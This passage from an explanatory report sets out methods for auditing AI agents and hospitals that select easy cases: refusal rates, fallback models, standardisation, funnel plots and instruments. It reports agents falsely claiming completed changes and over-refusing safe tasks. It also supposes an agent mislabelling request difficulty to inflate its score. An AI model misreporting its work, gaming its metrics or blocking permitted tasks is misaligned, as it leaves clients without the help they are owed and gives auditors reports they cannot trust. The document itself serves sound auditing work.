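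The behavior in the last row of the table is the hardest to detect from a transcript. Suppose a client asks an agent to correct an address on twelve accounts. If the agent corrects the three simple ones and reports that the address is up to date, the task looks finished to the client. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) reports similar false claims. In 290 of the 918 runs that contained some violation, the agent falsely claimed to have made a change. Auditors can check for this by comparing the original request with the final state of the records.

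In the same benchmark, one model, Nova Pro, finished 64 runs with no violations but also no correct results, so a lack of violations is not evidence that a model did useful work.

### Three rates for agents that pause

A single refusal rate can't separate justified refusals from unjustified ones. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes three rates, based on test scenarios in which the right response is known. In a hazardous scenario, the agent lacks something it needs before acting, such as the amount of a bonus or permission to delete a database. In a safe scenario, the user has supplied that information or permission.

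- Safety rate: the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent blocks the action.
- Usability rate: the share of safe scenarios in which the agent completes the task without unnecessary obstacles.
- Informed refusal rate: the share of blocks in hazardous scenarios that name what is missing.

The study used 144 simulated scenarios from personnel management and computer operations, 120 of them hazardous and 24 safe. It tested seven models under three conditions: with no policy on pausing, with a written instruction to pause when something was missing, and with a checkpoint. The checkpoint is software outside the model that intercepts each action and checks for missing information, unconfirmed conditions and missing approval. Each cell below gives the safety rate followed by the usability rate.

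| Model | No policy | Instruction only | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% / 70.8% | 77.5% / 79.2% | 90.0% / 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2% / 25.0% | 75.8% / 4.2% | 90.8% / 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |
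| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2% / 54.2% | 77.5% / 66.7% | 88.3% / 83.3% |

GPT-4o's safety rate rose by 30 points with the instruction, but the model completed only one of the 24 safe tasks. An auditor who saw only the safety rate would have recorded a large improvement.

The sum of the two rates also shows whether an agent can tell the scenarios apart. An agent that blocked 70% of everything at random would have a safety rate of about 70% and a usability rate of no more than about 30%, so its sum would be no more than about 100%. The sum for GPT-4o with the instruction is only 87.5%. Both Claude models are also below 100% without the checkpoint, so their pauses were no better targeted than random ones.

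Another language model estimated that the informed refusal rate without a policy ranged from 49% for Llama to 96% for Claude Opus 4.6. With the checkpoint, the rate was 100% for every model, but only because the software always names the check that failed.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call their evidence preliminary. Each of the 24 safe scenarios counts for 4.2 points. GPT-4o's fall from 19 completed tasks to one is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 18 and 22 under the checkpoint could easily be. The scenarios are also variations on 24 originals, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated scenarios would. The design is still useful for an audit, because pairing each hazardous task with a safe version shows whether an agent declines for the stated reason.

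### When another model answers

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 behind classifiers that screen prompts on topics such as biology and computer security. Flagged prompts never reach the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers them instead, while developers using the API get a refusal unless they turn on the same fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic's coding tool records the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. An evaluator who reads only the answers would therefore attribute another model's answers to Fable 5.

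Evaluators differ in how they score the fallback's answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted them towards Fable 5's score and reported that the fallback was involved in about 8% of tasks in its index. Vals AI, another company that tests models, published two scores, one that includes the fallback's answers and one that treats every refusal as a failure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* lists the four tests that the fallback affected most, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

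Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the fallback assisted Fable 5.1 on 23 of 267 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. The two published scores imply that 16 of those 23 tasks succeeded, so the model solved 211 of the other 244 by itself. The figures in the last column below come from similar calculations.

| Test and model | Fallback's answers count | Refusals count as failures | Flagged tasks left out |
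|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 93.2% | 55.6% | 89% to 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |

Fable 5 ranked second on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8's answers to the questions Fable 5 refused were counted, and 94th when refusals were scored as wrong. The two scores differ by 37.6 points, the share of all questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after a refusal. Fable 5 therefore refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions, and Opus 4.8 got at least 85% of those right. The refused questions do not look especially hard, which fits a filter that works by topic.

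The first column shows what a customer gets with the fallback turned on, and the second shows what the customer gets from Fable 5 alone. Leaving out flagged tasks gives the success rate among attempted tasks, which is a poor guide to performance on the whole test when the model attempts only about 60% of it. An evaluator should publish the first two scores with the share of flagged tasks, so readers can see how much the rule matters.

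That share can be compared over time only if its unit stays the same. In June, the fallback's share was 8% of tasks. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that the fallback produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output, measured in tokens, the pieces of text that models process. These figures don't show that the fallback became half as common, because 4% of the tokens could come from far more than 4% of the tasks if the safeguard mostly flags short science questions.

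### One point on the curve

A deployed agent has one coverage and one risk, and an outside auditor usually cannot change its threshold to measure others. Retraining the agent with a different reward for abstaining may not change its coverage much. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of TruthRL with three such rewards, and in eight of nine settings their coverage differed by less than 5 points.

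The auditor can still match coverage by adjusting the other system in the comparison. Suppose the weaker support agent from the first example attempts everything, while the stronger one still declines 240 requests. The weaker agent then solves 78.9% of eligible requests and the stronger one 69.4%. If the weaker agent kept only its 760 easiest requests, it would attempt 600 easy and 160 medium ones and solve 564 + 112 = 676, or 88.9% of its attempts, compared with 91.3% for the stronger agent. The stronger agent therefore does better at equal coverage, but the weaker one, as configured, solves more of the clients' problems. Matching coverage this way requires a usable measure of confidence or difficulty for the weaker agent's requests.

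### Coverage by group

An average score can hide a type of question that a system almost always refuses. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on questions about biology and computer security. The overall index would mislead a biologist about how useful the model is for her work. By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the fallback was used on only 2% of a set of office tasks.

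Language can divide users in the same way. Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, built a system that sorts medical notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi and defers uncertain ones to a clinician. At 72.3% coverage, it classified 84.4% of the accepted notes correctly, compared with 71.5% when it accepted every note. Per hundred notes, deferral avoided about 17 errors and gave up about 10 correct classifications.

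One of the system's rules defers any note with a high risk of language inconsistency. This may be sensible, but coverage could then differ widely between languages. If four-fifths of the notes were in one language with 88% coverage, and the rest had 9.5%, overall coverage would still be 72.3%. Clinicians working in the other languages would get little help from the system.

Making errors more equal between groups can reduce coverage. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, studied a standard method that sets one threshold to keep the average error rate within a limit. When the mix of groups shifted, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting a separate threshold for each group eliminated these violations on one of two benchmarks for two of the three models, but lowered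 coverage by 22 to 37 points. On the harder benchmark, some models met the limit only by abstaining on everything. An auditor who checks only the errors in each group would approve such a system, so the report also needs to include coverage for each group.

The auditor should choose the groups before seeing the results, for example by language, topic, type of client and difficulty, and report the number of cases in each. A small group can still be informative if its coverage is very high or very low. If an agent attempts none of 30 randomly chosen requests from a group, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true coverage there is below 10%. If it attempts 20 of the 30, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, and the auditor needs more requests before comparing that group with the average.

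## Comparing results at equal difficulty

An auditor who knows how hard each case is can compare providers on equally hard cases. The simplest method is stratification, in which the auditor sorts the cases into groups of similar difficulty, called strata, and calculates a success rate for each. The support agent in the earlier example solves 95% of easy requests, 80% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones, whether it attempts all 1,000 requests or only 760. Because these rates stay the same, the agent did not improve when its headline score rose from 85.0% to 91.3%.

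A real audit may need dozens of strata, and most readers want a single number. Standardisation combines the rates into one.

### Direct and indirect standardisation

Direct standardisation applies the provider's success rate in each stratum to the mix of eligible cases:

directly standardised rate = Σ wₖ × sₖ

- wₖ is the share of eligible cases in stratum k.
- sₖ is the provider's success rate on the cases it attempted in that stratum.

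For the agent that attempts 760 requests, this gives 0.6 × 95% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 85.0%, the same as when it attempts every request.

Indirect standardisation keeps the provider's own mix of cases and compares its results with those of a reference:

observed-to-expected ratio = O / E, where E = Σ nₖ × rₖ

- O is the number of successes the provider had.
- nₖ is the number of cases it attempted in stratum k.
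- rₖ is the reference success rate in that stratum.

If the reference rates come from a month in which the agent attempted everything, the expected number of successes is 570 + 120 + 4 = 694. The observed number is also 694, so the ratio is 1.00. The apparent gain disappears under both methods.

Hospital report cards usually use the indirect method and count deaths or readmissions, so a ratio above 1 is bad because it means more of them than expected. Doyle, Graves and Gruber explain in *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* that the expected number typically comes from a logistic regression that predicts each patient's risk from age, sex and recorded illnesses. The American models leave out race and income because adjusting for them would hide any difference in the care that hospitals give to poorer or minority patients.

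The indirect method works better with small samples. The direct method gives the agent's 40% success rate on hard requests a weight of 10%, although that rate comes from only ten attempts. This alone adds about 1.5 percentage points to the standard error of the final figure. Neither method counts the 240 declined requests, so the auditor should report coverage next to either result.

### Two hospitals that give the same care

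An observed-to-expected ratio compares a provider with the reference, so it can be used to compare two providers with each other only if their case mixes are similar. Doyle and colleagues illustrate this with two hospitals, A and B, that treat patients equally well. At both, 5% of healthy patients and 30% of sick patients return to hospital after discharge. The expected rates under the national model are 5% and 20%, so both hospitals are average with healthy patients and equally poor with sick ones.

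Suppose each hospital has 1,000 patients, but A treats mostly healthy ones and B mostly sick ones.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients | 900 | 100 |
| Sick patients | 100 | 900 |
| Observed readmissions | 45 + 30 = 75 | 5 + 270 = 275 |
| Expected readmissions | 45 + 20 = 65 | 5 + 180 = 185 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Directly standardised rate, for equal numbers of healthy and sick patients | 17.5% | 17.5% |

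Hospital B looks much worse, although a patient would do equally well at either hospital. Each ratio correctly compares a hospital with an average hospital that has the same patients. But ranking the two hospitals by these ratios is a mistake, because A's ratio mostly reflects its care of healthy patients and B's mostly reflects its care of sick ones.

A better comparison applies one provider's rates to the other's cases. *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios* (Evans, Seaton and Manktelow, 2013) did this for 11 British units that care for premature babies, estimating a mortality model from each unit in turn and using it to predict deaths at the others. In the example, A's rates predict 5 + 270 = 275 readmissions among B's patients, the same number B had.

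The same flaw lets a weak provider raise its adjusted score by declining hard cases. The weaker support agent solves 94% of easy requests, 70% of medium ones and 15% of hard ones. With the stronger agent's rates as the reference, it scores 789/850, or 0.93, if it attempts everything, and 564/570, or 0.99, if it attempts only the 600 easy requests. For indirect standardisation to remove the reward for selecting easy cases, the provider must therefore trail the reference by the same proportion at every level of difficulty.

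The distortion may be small when providers have similar cases. *Direct risk standardisation* tested a direct method that groups patients by predicted risk of death. For English hospitals, the method's results were very close to those of a published mortality ratio that uses the indirect method. The distortion may be larger for two AI agents if one attempts every task and the other attempts only password resets, because their cases differ much more than those of two general hospitals.

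### Hip and knee replacements in the Netherlands

An auditor can also restrict the comparison to cases that both providers commonly handle. *Time trends in case-mix and risk of revision* (Van Dooren, Bos and colleagues, 2024) compares private and public hospitals using national register data on 476,312 hip and knee replacements between 2014 and 2022. The outcome was revision, a further operation to exchange, add or remove part of the artificial joint.

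Private hospitals had easier patients. Among people receiving a new hip, 16% of private patients were 75 or older, compared with 34% of public patients. Before surgery, 1.6% of private patients were in the two poorest categories of general health, compared with 23% of public patients. This gap exists partly because the Dutch health inspectorate advises private hospitals not to treat patients in those categories.

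Van Dooren and colleagues then kept only osteoarthritis patients who were in good general health, no older than 75, not obese, and living in areas of moderate or high socioeconomic status. Private hospitals still had lower revision rates in this group, although the researchers had expected similar rates.

| Operation | Revised within five years, private | Revised within five years, public | Adjusted hazard ratio (confidence interval) |
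|---|---|---|---|
| Hip replacement | 1.7% | 2.4% | 0.8 (0.7 to 0.9) |
| Total knee replacement | 3.3% | 4.1% | 0.8 (0.7 to 0.9) |
| Partial knee replacement | 4.5% | 5.3% | 0.8 (0.6 to 0.98) |

A hazard ratio of 0.8 means the risk of revision at any given time was about 20% lower after an operation in a private hospital. The study's abstract gives 0.7 for hips, but the full results give 0.8.

Selection therefore does not seem to explain the whole advantage, but some selection may remain after the restriction. The register does not fully record uncontrolled diabetes, for instance, or how complicated each operation was. Surgeons at private hospitals may also be slower to recommend a revision. The restricted group contains 57% of the private hip replacements and 28% of the public ones, so the result doesn't show how private hospitals would do with the patients they seldom treat.

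Adjusting for a provider's own choices can hide differences in the quality of care. For hips, Van Dooren and colleagues adjusted for the surgical approach, the side from which the surgeon reaches the joint. Private hospitals more often used the anterior approach, which has been linked to fewer revisions in the Dutch register. But the surgeon chooses the approach, so this adjustment may remove part of the benefit of better care. Van Dooren and colleagues also cite an Australian study in which private hospitals had more revisions until the researchers adjusted for the choice of implant. A patient deciding where to have surgery would want to know about the poorer implants. An auditor should therefore adjust only for differences between clients that existed before the provider made any choices.

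The register also records revisions no matter which hospital performs them. Nearly half of the hip revisions that followed surgery in a private hospital were done at a different hospital. A private hospital that counted only the patients who came back would have missed them, just as an AI vendor misses a failure if the client takes the problem to somebody else.

### Measuring the difficulty of AI tasks in advance

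Hospitals have a long list of recorded risk factors, while an auditor of AI agents usually has to create a measure of difficulty that is independent of what the agent did. If the auditor labelled requests as hard because the agent failed them, the comparison would make allowances for every failure. Declined requests couldn't be labelled this way because they have no outcome. Labels assigned by the agent are also unreliable, because the agent would benefit from calling a request hard.

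One independent measure is the time a skilled person needs. METR's time horizon, used in its 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, puts AI models on this scale. A simple version of the idea is:

P = 1 / (1 + t/h)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person would need and h is the agent's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 2-hour horizon would solve 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. If it attempted only half-hour tasks, its success rate would be 80%, but its estimated horizon would still be 2 hours. That estimate would be extrapolated from shorter tasks, and it would be too high if the agent chose tasks that were unusually easy for their length.

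How long a task takes people is an imperfect guide to its difficulty for AI, because some long tasks are not hard for AI. Expert ratings can account for this if the experts know what is hard for AI systems. The experts should see only the original request, and two of them should rate a sample independently to check that they agree. Such forecasts seem somewhat informative. In TFD's reanalysis of METR's data, the estimated time saving was larger on the tasks where developers had expected AI to save the most time.

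Reference models are cheaper for large audits. The auditor gives every eligible request, including those the agent declined, to several other models and measures its difficulty by the share of models that fail. The models work in a copy of the company's systems, where their actions have no real consequences. Zhang and colleagues used a single reference, the original model, to judge the difficulty of the questions that TruthRL declined. But a model built on the same underlying model as the agent probably has similar weaknesses, so the auditor should use models from several developers.

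Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of solvers together:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the solver's ability.
- b is the task's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a measures how sharply the task separates strong solvers from weak ones.

From a table of which solvers succeeded at which tasks, the auditor estimates the solver abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. The auditor can then compare two agents that attempted different tasks, provided other solvers attempted tasks from both sets.

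The simplest version sets a to 1 for every task. The gap in ability between two agents then equals the difference in their log-odds of success, log(P / (1 − P)), and should be the same on every task. For the two support agents, this difference is 0.19 on easy requests, 0.54 on medium ones and 1.33 on hard ones. The simplest version would estimate a small gap if both agents attempted only easy requests and a large one if they attempted only hard ones, so case mix would affect the result again. Letting a vary between tasks solves this but requires more data.

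The auditor should estimate difficulty from the other solvers' results before calculating the agent's ability. The ability estimate will still be too high if the agent can recognise the particular tasks it would fail and declines them for reasons that the difficulty estimate, b, does not capture.

### Strata that are empty or too coarse

Direct standardisation needs a success rate for every stratum, and a provider that avoids hard cases may have none for the hardest. Strata can also be empty without any selection, because many risk factors produce many combinations. *Direct risk standardisation* examined 146 English hospitals and found that every one had combinations with no patients. The usable weights, which should have added up to 1, often came to less than 0.8.

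If an agent attempts only easy requests, it is better to report its score as a range, from 57% if it would fail every medium and hard request to 97% if it would solve them all. Scaling the remaining weights up to 1, a common fix, restores the misleading score: 0.57 / 0.6 = 95%. It assumes that the agent would do as well on the missing strata as on the ones it attempted, which is the assumption the audit should test.

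Merging strata fills the gaps but lets a provider select easier cases within each merged stratum. Suppose half of the medium requests have a 90% chance of success and the other half 70%. If the agent attempts only the easier half, it solves 135 of those 150 requests, instead of the 120 expected from an even mix. Its directly standardised rate is 88% and its observed-to-expected ratio 1.02, although it is no better than before. Splitting the class in two would reveal the selection, because the harder half would contain no attempts.

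*The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of newborn babies' condition, warns that dividing cases into smaller groups makes real changes harder to detect, and that monitoring more groups produces more false alarms. The study used just two groups, first births and later ones, after a more detailed model fitted poorly.

Surgeons worry about the opposite error, that coarse adjustment penalises anyone who accepts the sickest patients. Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2*, review evidence that surgeons who accept these patients usually aren't penalised. Among 44,918 bypass patients in New York between 1990 and 1992, 15.88% of high-risk patients died, compared with 1.96% of the others. After risk adjustment, the rates were 2.94% for high-risk patients and 3.02% for the others. In a study of 1,002 American sites between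 2008 and 2010, the fifth of sites with the highest-risk patients had 20% fewer deaths than expected.

These results suggest that a typical heart surgeon would gain little in the adjusted figures by avoiding high-risk patients. They do not rule out selection among those patients. Both studies included only patients who had surgery, so if surgeons had turned away the worst cases in the high-risk group, the remaining ones would also have done better than the model predicted.

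### Risk factors that mean different things

Adjustment can make a comparison worse when providers record the same cases differently. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with two identical hospitals, each with 1,500 deaths among 7,000 patients spread evenly over seven levels of additional illness. Hospital A records every patient correctly, and the model predicts 1,500 deaths there. Hospital B often records too few illnesses, so its patients look healthier and the model predicts only 743 deaths. On the usual scale, where 100 is average, A scores 100 and B scores 202. The adjustment makes B look about twice as dangerous as A, although the unadjusted comparison correctly showed them as equal.

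Two hospitals can also apply the same label to different kinds of patients. Emergency patients are usually very ill, so the model predicts more deaths among them. If a hospital also admits people with minor problems as emergencies, the model predicts too many deaths and the hospital looks safer than it is. Assuming that a risk factor means the same thing everywhere is called the constant risk fallacy.

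Mohammed and colleagues looked for this problem at four English hospitals with ratios from 88 to 143. Their test adds terms to the model's prediction:

log-odds of death = predicted log-odds + hospital effect + c × risk factor

c was estimated separately for each hospital. A value close to zero means that the risk factor has the same relation to death at that hospital as in the national model. The values were close to zero for sex and neighbourhood deprivation but not for emergency admission, where the odds of death were between 38% and 355% higher than the model allowed for.

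A test can fail because the adjustment is wrong or because a hospital really gives emergency patients worse care, so Mohammed and colleagues looked for the cause. The share of emergency patients who went home the same day ranged from 10.4% to 20.4% across hospitals, which suggests different admission policies. The hospital with the lowest mortality ratio also recorded the most diagnoses per patient, and the differences in the effect of additional illnesses shrank as all four hospitals recorded more diagnoses.

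The size of the problem is disputed. In *Monitoring mortality*, Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009) replied for the unit that produced the ratios and called the two-hospital example extreme and artificial. According to *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*, leaving additional illnesses out of the adjustment changed the ratio by more than 5 points at only 16% of English hospital trusts. So poor recording of these illnesses probably does not distort most hospitals' scores much, but the 16% figure does not cover emergency admission, which had the larger effects.

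An auditor can identify the least reliable risk factors by asking whether the recorded value would change if the same client went to another provider. A diagnosis might change, while a patient's age would not. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores* gives the example of two identical unconscious stroke patients, one recorded as a stroke and the other as a faint. Its own model uses blood test results and vital signs instead of diagnoses. For AI agents, "urgent" is a risky adjuster because one company may use it only for system failures and another for any angry customer. Applying one fixed procedure to the text of every client's first message is safer than relying on each vendor's categories.

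### Inflated severity coding

Differences in recording can be deliberate. A hospital that records more risk factors raises its expected number of deaths, which lowers its ratio of observed to expected deaths even if no more patients survive. Shahian and colleagues report figures that Green and Wintfeld collected on New York's bypass patients before and after the first report cards.

| Recorded condition | 1989 | 1991 |
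|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Congestive heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Chronic lung disease | 6.9% | 17.4% |
| Unstable angina | 14.9% | 21.8% |
| Weak pumping by the heart | 18.9% | 22.2% |

Kidney failure is unlikely to have become seven times as common in two years. Green and Wintfeld suggested that some hospitals had exaggerated their patients' illnesses. Chassin and colleagues replied that most of the increase came from changed definitions and from under-recording in 1989, which the state had found and corrected. They said the figures then stabilised. Both explanations weaken a comparison of 1989 with later years, because the adjustment would credit surgeons for treating sicker patients even if only the recording had changed. They also make it harder to settle the dispute over whether New York's bypass patients really became sicker. The state did find some hospitals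 that exaggerated risk factors and some that left out patients who had died.

Massachusetts shows why an auditor might still want to add risk factors. After the state began publishing results for angioplasty in 2003, the share of angioplasty patients who were in shock, a life-threatening failure of the circulation, fell from 2.28% to 1.29% in two years. In late 2005 the state added a "compassionate use" category for the most desperate cases, such as patients who needed resuscitation before the procedure. Among patients with shock or a severe type of heart attack, only 1.7% were in this category, but they accounted for more than 21% of the deaths. By 2007 the share of patients in shock had risen to 1.7%, which suggests that doctors had become more willing to treat them.

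Hospitals also have an incentive to put too many cases in such a category. Reviewers confirmed only 91 of the 128 cases (71%) that hospitals submitted under it in 2009, though the share rose to 78% in 2014. Some of the rejected cases may have been honest mistakes, but without the review they would all have raised the expected number of deaths.

An AI agent that labels its own requests could gain in the same way. Suppose it attempts all 1,000 requests and solves 850, but records 100 of the medium ones as hard. The expected number of successes falls from 850 to 570 + 160 + 80 = 810, and the ratio rises from 1.00 to 1.05. The auditor can have someone else relabel a random sample, along with every request whose label greatly lowers the expected chance of success. To find omitted failures, the auditor can compare the submitted cases with an independent log, as heart surgery audits do with operating-room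 records.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Even with perfect adjustment, chance will put some providers above the average and some below it. A funnel plot shows how much difference to expect. Each provider is a point, with its number of cases on the horizontal axis and its observed-to-expected ratio on the vertical axis. Lines above and below 1 mark the range that would contain about 95% of average providers. They are far apart for small providers and close together for large ones, which gives the plot its shape. For successes, the lines are at:

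1 ± 1.96 × √(Σ p(1 − p)) / E

Here p is the expected chance of success for each case, and the sum covers all the cases the provider attempted. If the agents attempt requests in the eligible mix of 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, the limits are:

| Requests attempted | Range for an average agent | Position of the weaker agent, at 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 to 1.10 | Inside |
| 200 | 0.95 to 1.05 | Outside |
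| 1,000 | 0.98 to 1.02 | Outside |

A point inside the limits means there are too few cases to tell whether the provider differs from average. With 95% limits, about 5 of every 100 average providers will fall outside by chance, so an outlier is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the provider differs from average.

Adjustment can change which providers stand out. *Development of a data-driven case-mix adjustment model for comparison of hospital performance* plotted deaths within 30 days of a hip fracture at Dutch hospitals. Before adjustment, nine hospitals had significantly more deaths than expected. After adjustment, eight did, but only three were among the original nine. A hospital judged on the unadjusted plot could have faced an investigation because its patients were at higher risk, while another with poor results for its case mix went unnoticed.

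The limits assume that cases are independent, but a single software fault can produce 50 similar requests that an agent either solves or fails together. The real range is then wider than the formula gives. Patients are also clustered within hospitals. In *Massachusetts cardiac surgery report card*, Shahian, Torchiana and colleagues (2005) warn that ordinary logistic regression can exaggerate the differences between providers and produce false outliers. They expect more accurate results from hierarchical models, which treat each provider as one of a group and pull uncertain results towards the group's average.

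Selecting easy cases also makes a weak provider harder to detect. On the full mix of requests, the weaker support agent's expected score reaches the lower limit after about 100 requests. If it attempts only easy requests, it trails by one percentage point, and its expected score reaches the limit only after about 1,800 requests.

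## Using assignments that the provider did not choose

Comparing results at equal difficulty cannot correct for a feature that no database records, such as frailty. An auditor can get around this problem when a factor unrelated to difficulty determines which provider handles a case. Economists call such a factor an instrument.

### How an instrument works

Suppose two ambulance companies serve the same neighbourhood and take turns answering emergency calls, so their patients are equally ill on average. Each carries 1,000 patients, some to a public hospital and the rest to a private one. Company 1 takes 64% of its patients to the public hospital and company 2 takes 29%.

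Suppose also that the two hospitals give equally good care. Of each company's 1,000 patients, 290 would go to the public hospital whichever company came, and 30% of them die within a year. Another 360 would go to the private hospital either way, and 10% of them die within a year. The hospital depends on the company for the other 350, and 20% of them die within a year.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
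|---|---|---|---|
| Public hospital | 930 | 244 | 26.2% |
| Private hospital | 1,070 | 142 | 13.3% |
| Company 1 | 1,000 | 193 | 19.3% |
| Company 2 | 1,000 | 193 | 19.3% |

The public hospital looks twice as deadly because sicker patients go there. Comparing the companies instead of the hospitals correctly shows no difference.

The same comparison would reveal worse care if there were any. If the public hospital raised every patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points, company 1 would have 3.5 more deaths per hundred patients than company 2, because it takes 35 more patients in every hundred there. Dividing one difference by the other recovers the hospital's effect:

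effect = difference in outcomes / difference in share taken to the public hospital = 3.5 / 35 = 0.10

### The two equations and their conditions

Real studies cover thousands of companies and hospitals, so they replace this division with two regressions, a method called two-stage least squares:

H = a₀ + a₁Z + a₂X + v

M = b₀ + b₁Ĥ + b₂X + e

- Z is the instrument, for example the average score of the hospitals that an ambulance company uses.
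- H is the score of the hospital that treated the patient, and Ĥ is the value that the first equation predicts for it.
- M is the outcome, such as death within a year.
- X stands for the patient's recorded features, and v and e are errors.

Hidden frailty that leads a patient to a particular hospital ends up in v. It does not affect Ĥ, so b₁ measures the effect of the hospital rather than the effect of who goes there. This works under four conditions:

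- The instrument changes who handles the case.
- It is unrelated to the difficulty of the case, once the regression allows for X.
- It affects the outcome by no other route. A company with better paramedics would break this condition.
- It pushes cases in one direction only. If company 1 generally favours the public hospital, it must not take some patients to the private one whom company 2 would have taken to the public one.

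An auditor can check the first condition directly and the others only in part. Even when all four hold, the estimate covers only cases whose provider depends on the instrument, such as the 350 patients in the example.

### How ambulances choose hospitals

In *Measuring Returns to Hospital Care*, Doyle, Graves and colleagues (2015) surveyed 30 American cities with more than one ambulance company to find out why a patient gets one company rather than another. In some cities, dispatch software rotates calls between companies or sends the closest ambulance. In others, a neighbouring company steps in when the usual one is busy. These reasons have little to do with how ill the patient is.

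The ambulance companies favour different hospitals. Doyle and colleagues cite a 2001 report by Skura for the New York State Comptroller on New York City patients who lived in the same postal code as a public hospital. Private non-profit ambulances took 29% of them to that hospital, while fire department ambulances took 64%. Hospitals ran most of the private ambulances and stationed them on or near their own grounds, so the crews tended to return there. Doyle and colleagues then compared companies' destinations within 9,125 postal codes across the country. The companies differed significantly at the 10% level in 38% of these postal codes, when chance alone would produce such a result in about 10%.

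The researchers limited the study to 29 conditions for which patients can't easily put off going to hospital, such as stroke and hip fracture. They identified these conditions from the days on which patients arrived, since planned admissions drop at weekends but about two-sevenths of true emergencies arrive on a Saturday or Sunday.

For each patient, the instrument is an average over the company's other patients:

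Z = (sum of H over the company's other patients) / (N − 1)

N is the number of patients the company carried. The average leaves out the patient's own trip. If a frail woman insisted on a particular hospital and her trip were counted, her choice would become part of the instrument. Leaving it out matters most for small companies.

The regressions also control for age, sex, race, other illnesses, main diagnosis, year and postal code, so they compare neighbours with the same diagnosis who happened to get different ambulance companies. They control for details of the ambulance service too, including the distance travelled and whether the crew could give advanced life support.

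In the 2015 study, H was how much Medicare typically paid the hospital per patient. Among 351,701 patients, predicted mortality, based on age, illness and other recorded features, was almost the same (about 33%) whether the company favoured cheap or expensive hospitals. Actual mortality was 38.0% in the quarter of patients whose companies favoured the cheapest hospitals and between 35.1% and 36.6% in the other three quarters.

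In an ordinary regression, 10% higher spending was associated with a one-year death rate 0.2 percentage points lower. With the instrument, the reduction was 1.9 points. The difference suggests that expensive hospitals treat patients who are sicker in ways that aren't recorded, which hid most of the benefit in the ordinary regression. A separate comparison of people living on either side of ambulance boundaries in New York State also found lower mortality at expensive hospitals.

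### An audit that supported the scores

Doyle and colleagues later used the same instrument to test published quality scores, with data on 546,700 Medicare patients from 2008 to 2012. Their study also supplied the earlier two-hospital example. If hospitals owed their good scores to easy patients, a patient whom the ambulance happened to take to a high-scoring hospital would do no better there than elsewhere.

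The table shows the change in risk, in percentage points, from a low-scoring hospital to one that scores two standard deviations higher.

| Score on which the hospital does better | Patient's outcome | Ordinary regression | With the instrument | Instrument result relative to average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timely, effective treatment | Death within a year | −0.4 | −3.8 | 10% lower |
| Patients' experience | Readmission within 30 days | −1.1 | −2.1 | 14% lower |
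| Death rate | Death within 30 days | −1.1 | −2.1 | 12% lower |
| Readmission rate | Readmission within 30 days | −1.4 | −2.7 | 18% lower |

Doyle and colleagues put the benefit of a high-scoring hospital at 10% to 15% better outcomes. The audit largely supported the scores in this case, because the estimates grew once the instrument removed hidden selection of patients. They would have shrunk if selection of easy patients had inflated the scores.

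For the death-rate score, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.7 points, which excludes zero but includes the ordinary estimate of 1.1. The results are strong evidence that easy patients did not create the scores, but weaker evidence that the scores understate the differences between hospitals. Hospitals with low readmission rates had no clear advantage in deaths, so a good score did not predict every outcome.

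The third condition is the most doubtful. Companies that favoured hospitals with good treatment scores used crews with advanced life support 7 percentage points more often, and their patients travelled about 0.3 miles further. The regressions control for both differences but can't control for a crew's unrecorded skill. The later study cites an earlier finding that differences in deaths did not appear on the first day, when the crew's work should matter most. This is some reassurance, but the published version of the 2015 study had already dropped that check. A skilled crew may lower first-day deaths by delivering patients in better condition, or raise them by keeping very sick patients alive long enough to reach the hospital.

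To check the fourth condition, Doyle and colleagues recalculated the 2015 instrument separately for each category of disease, in case companies sent heart patients to one hospital and injured patients to another. The estimate was similar, but its standard error more than tripled, so the check could have missed a real problem.

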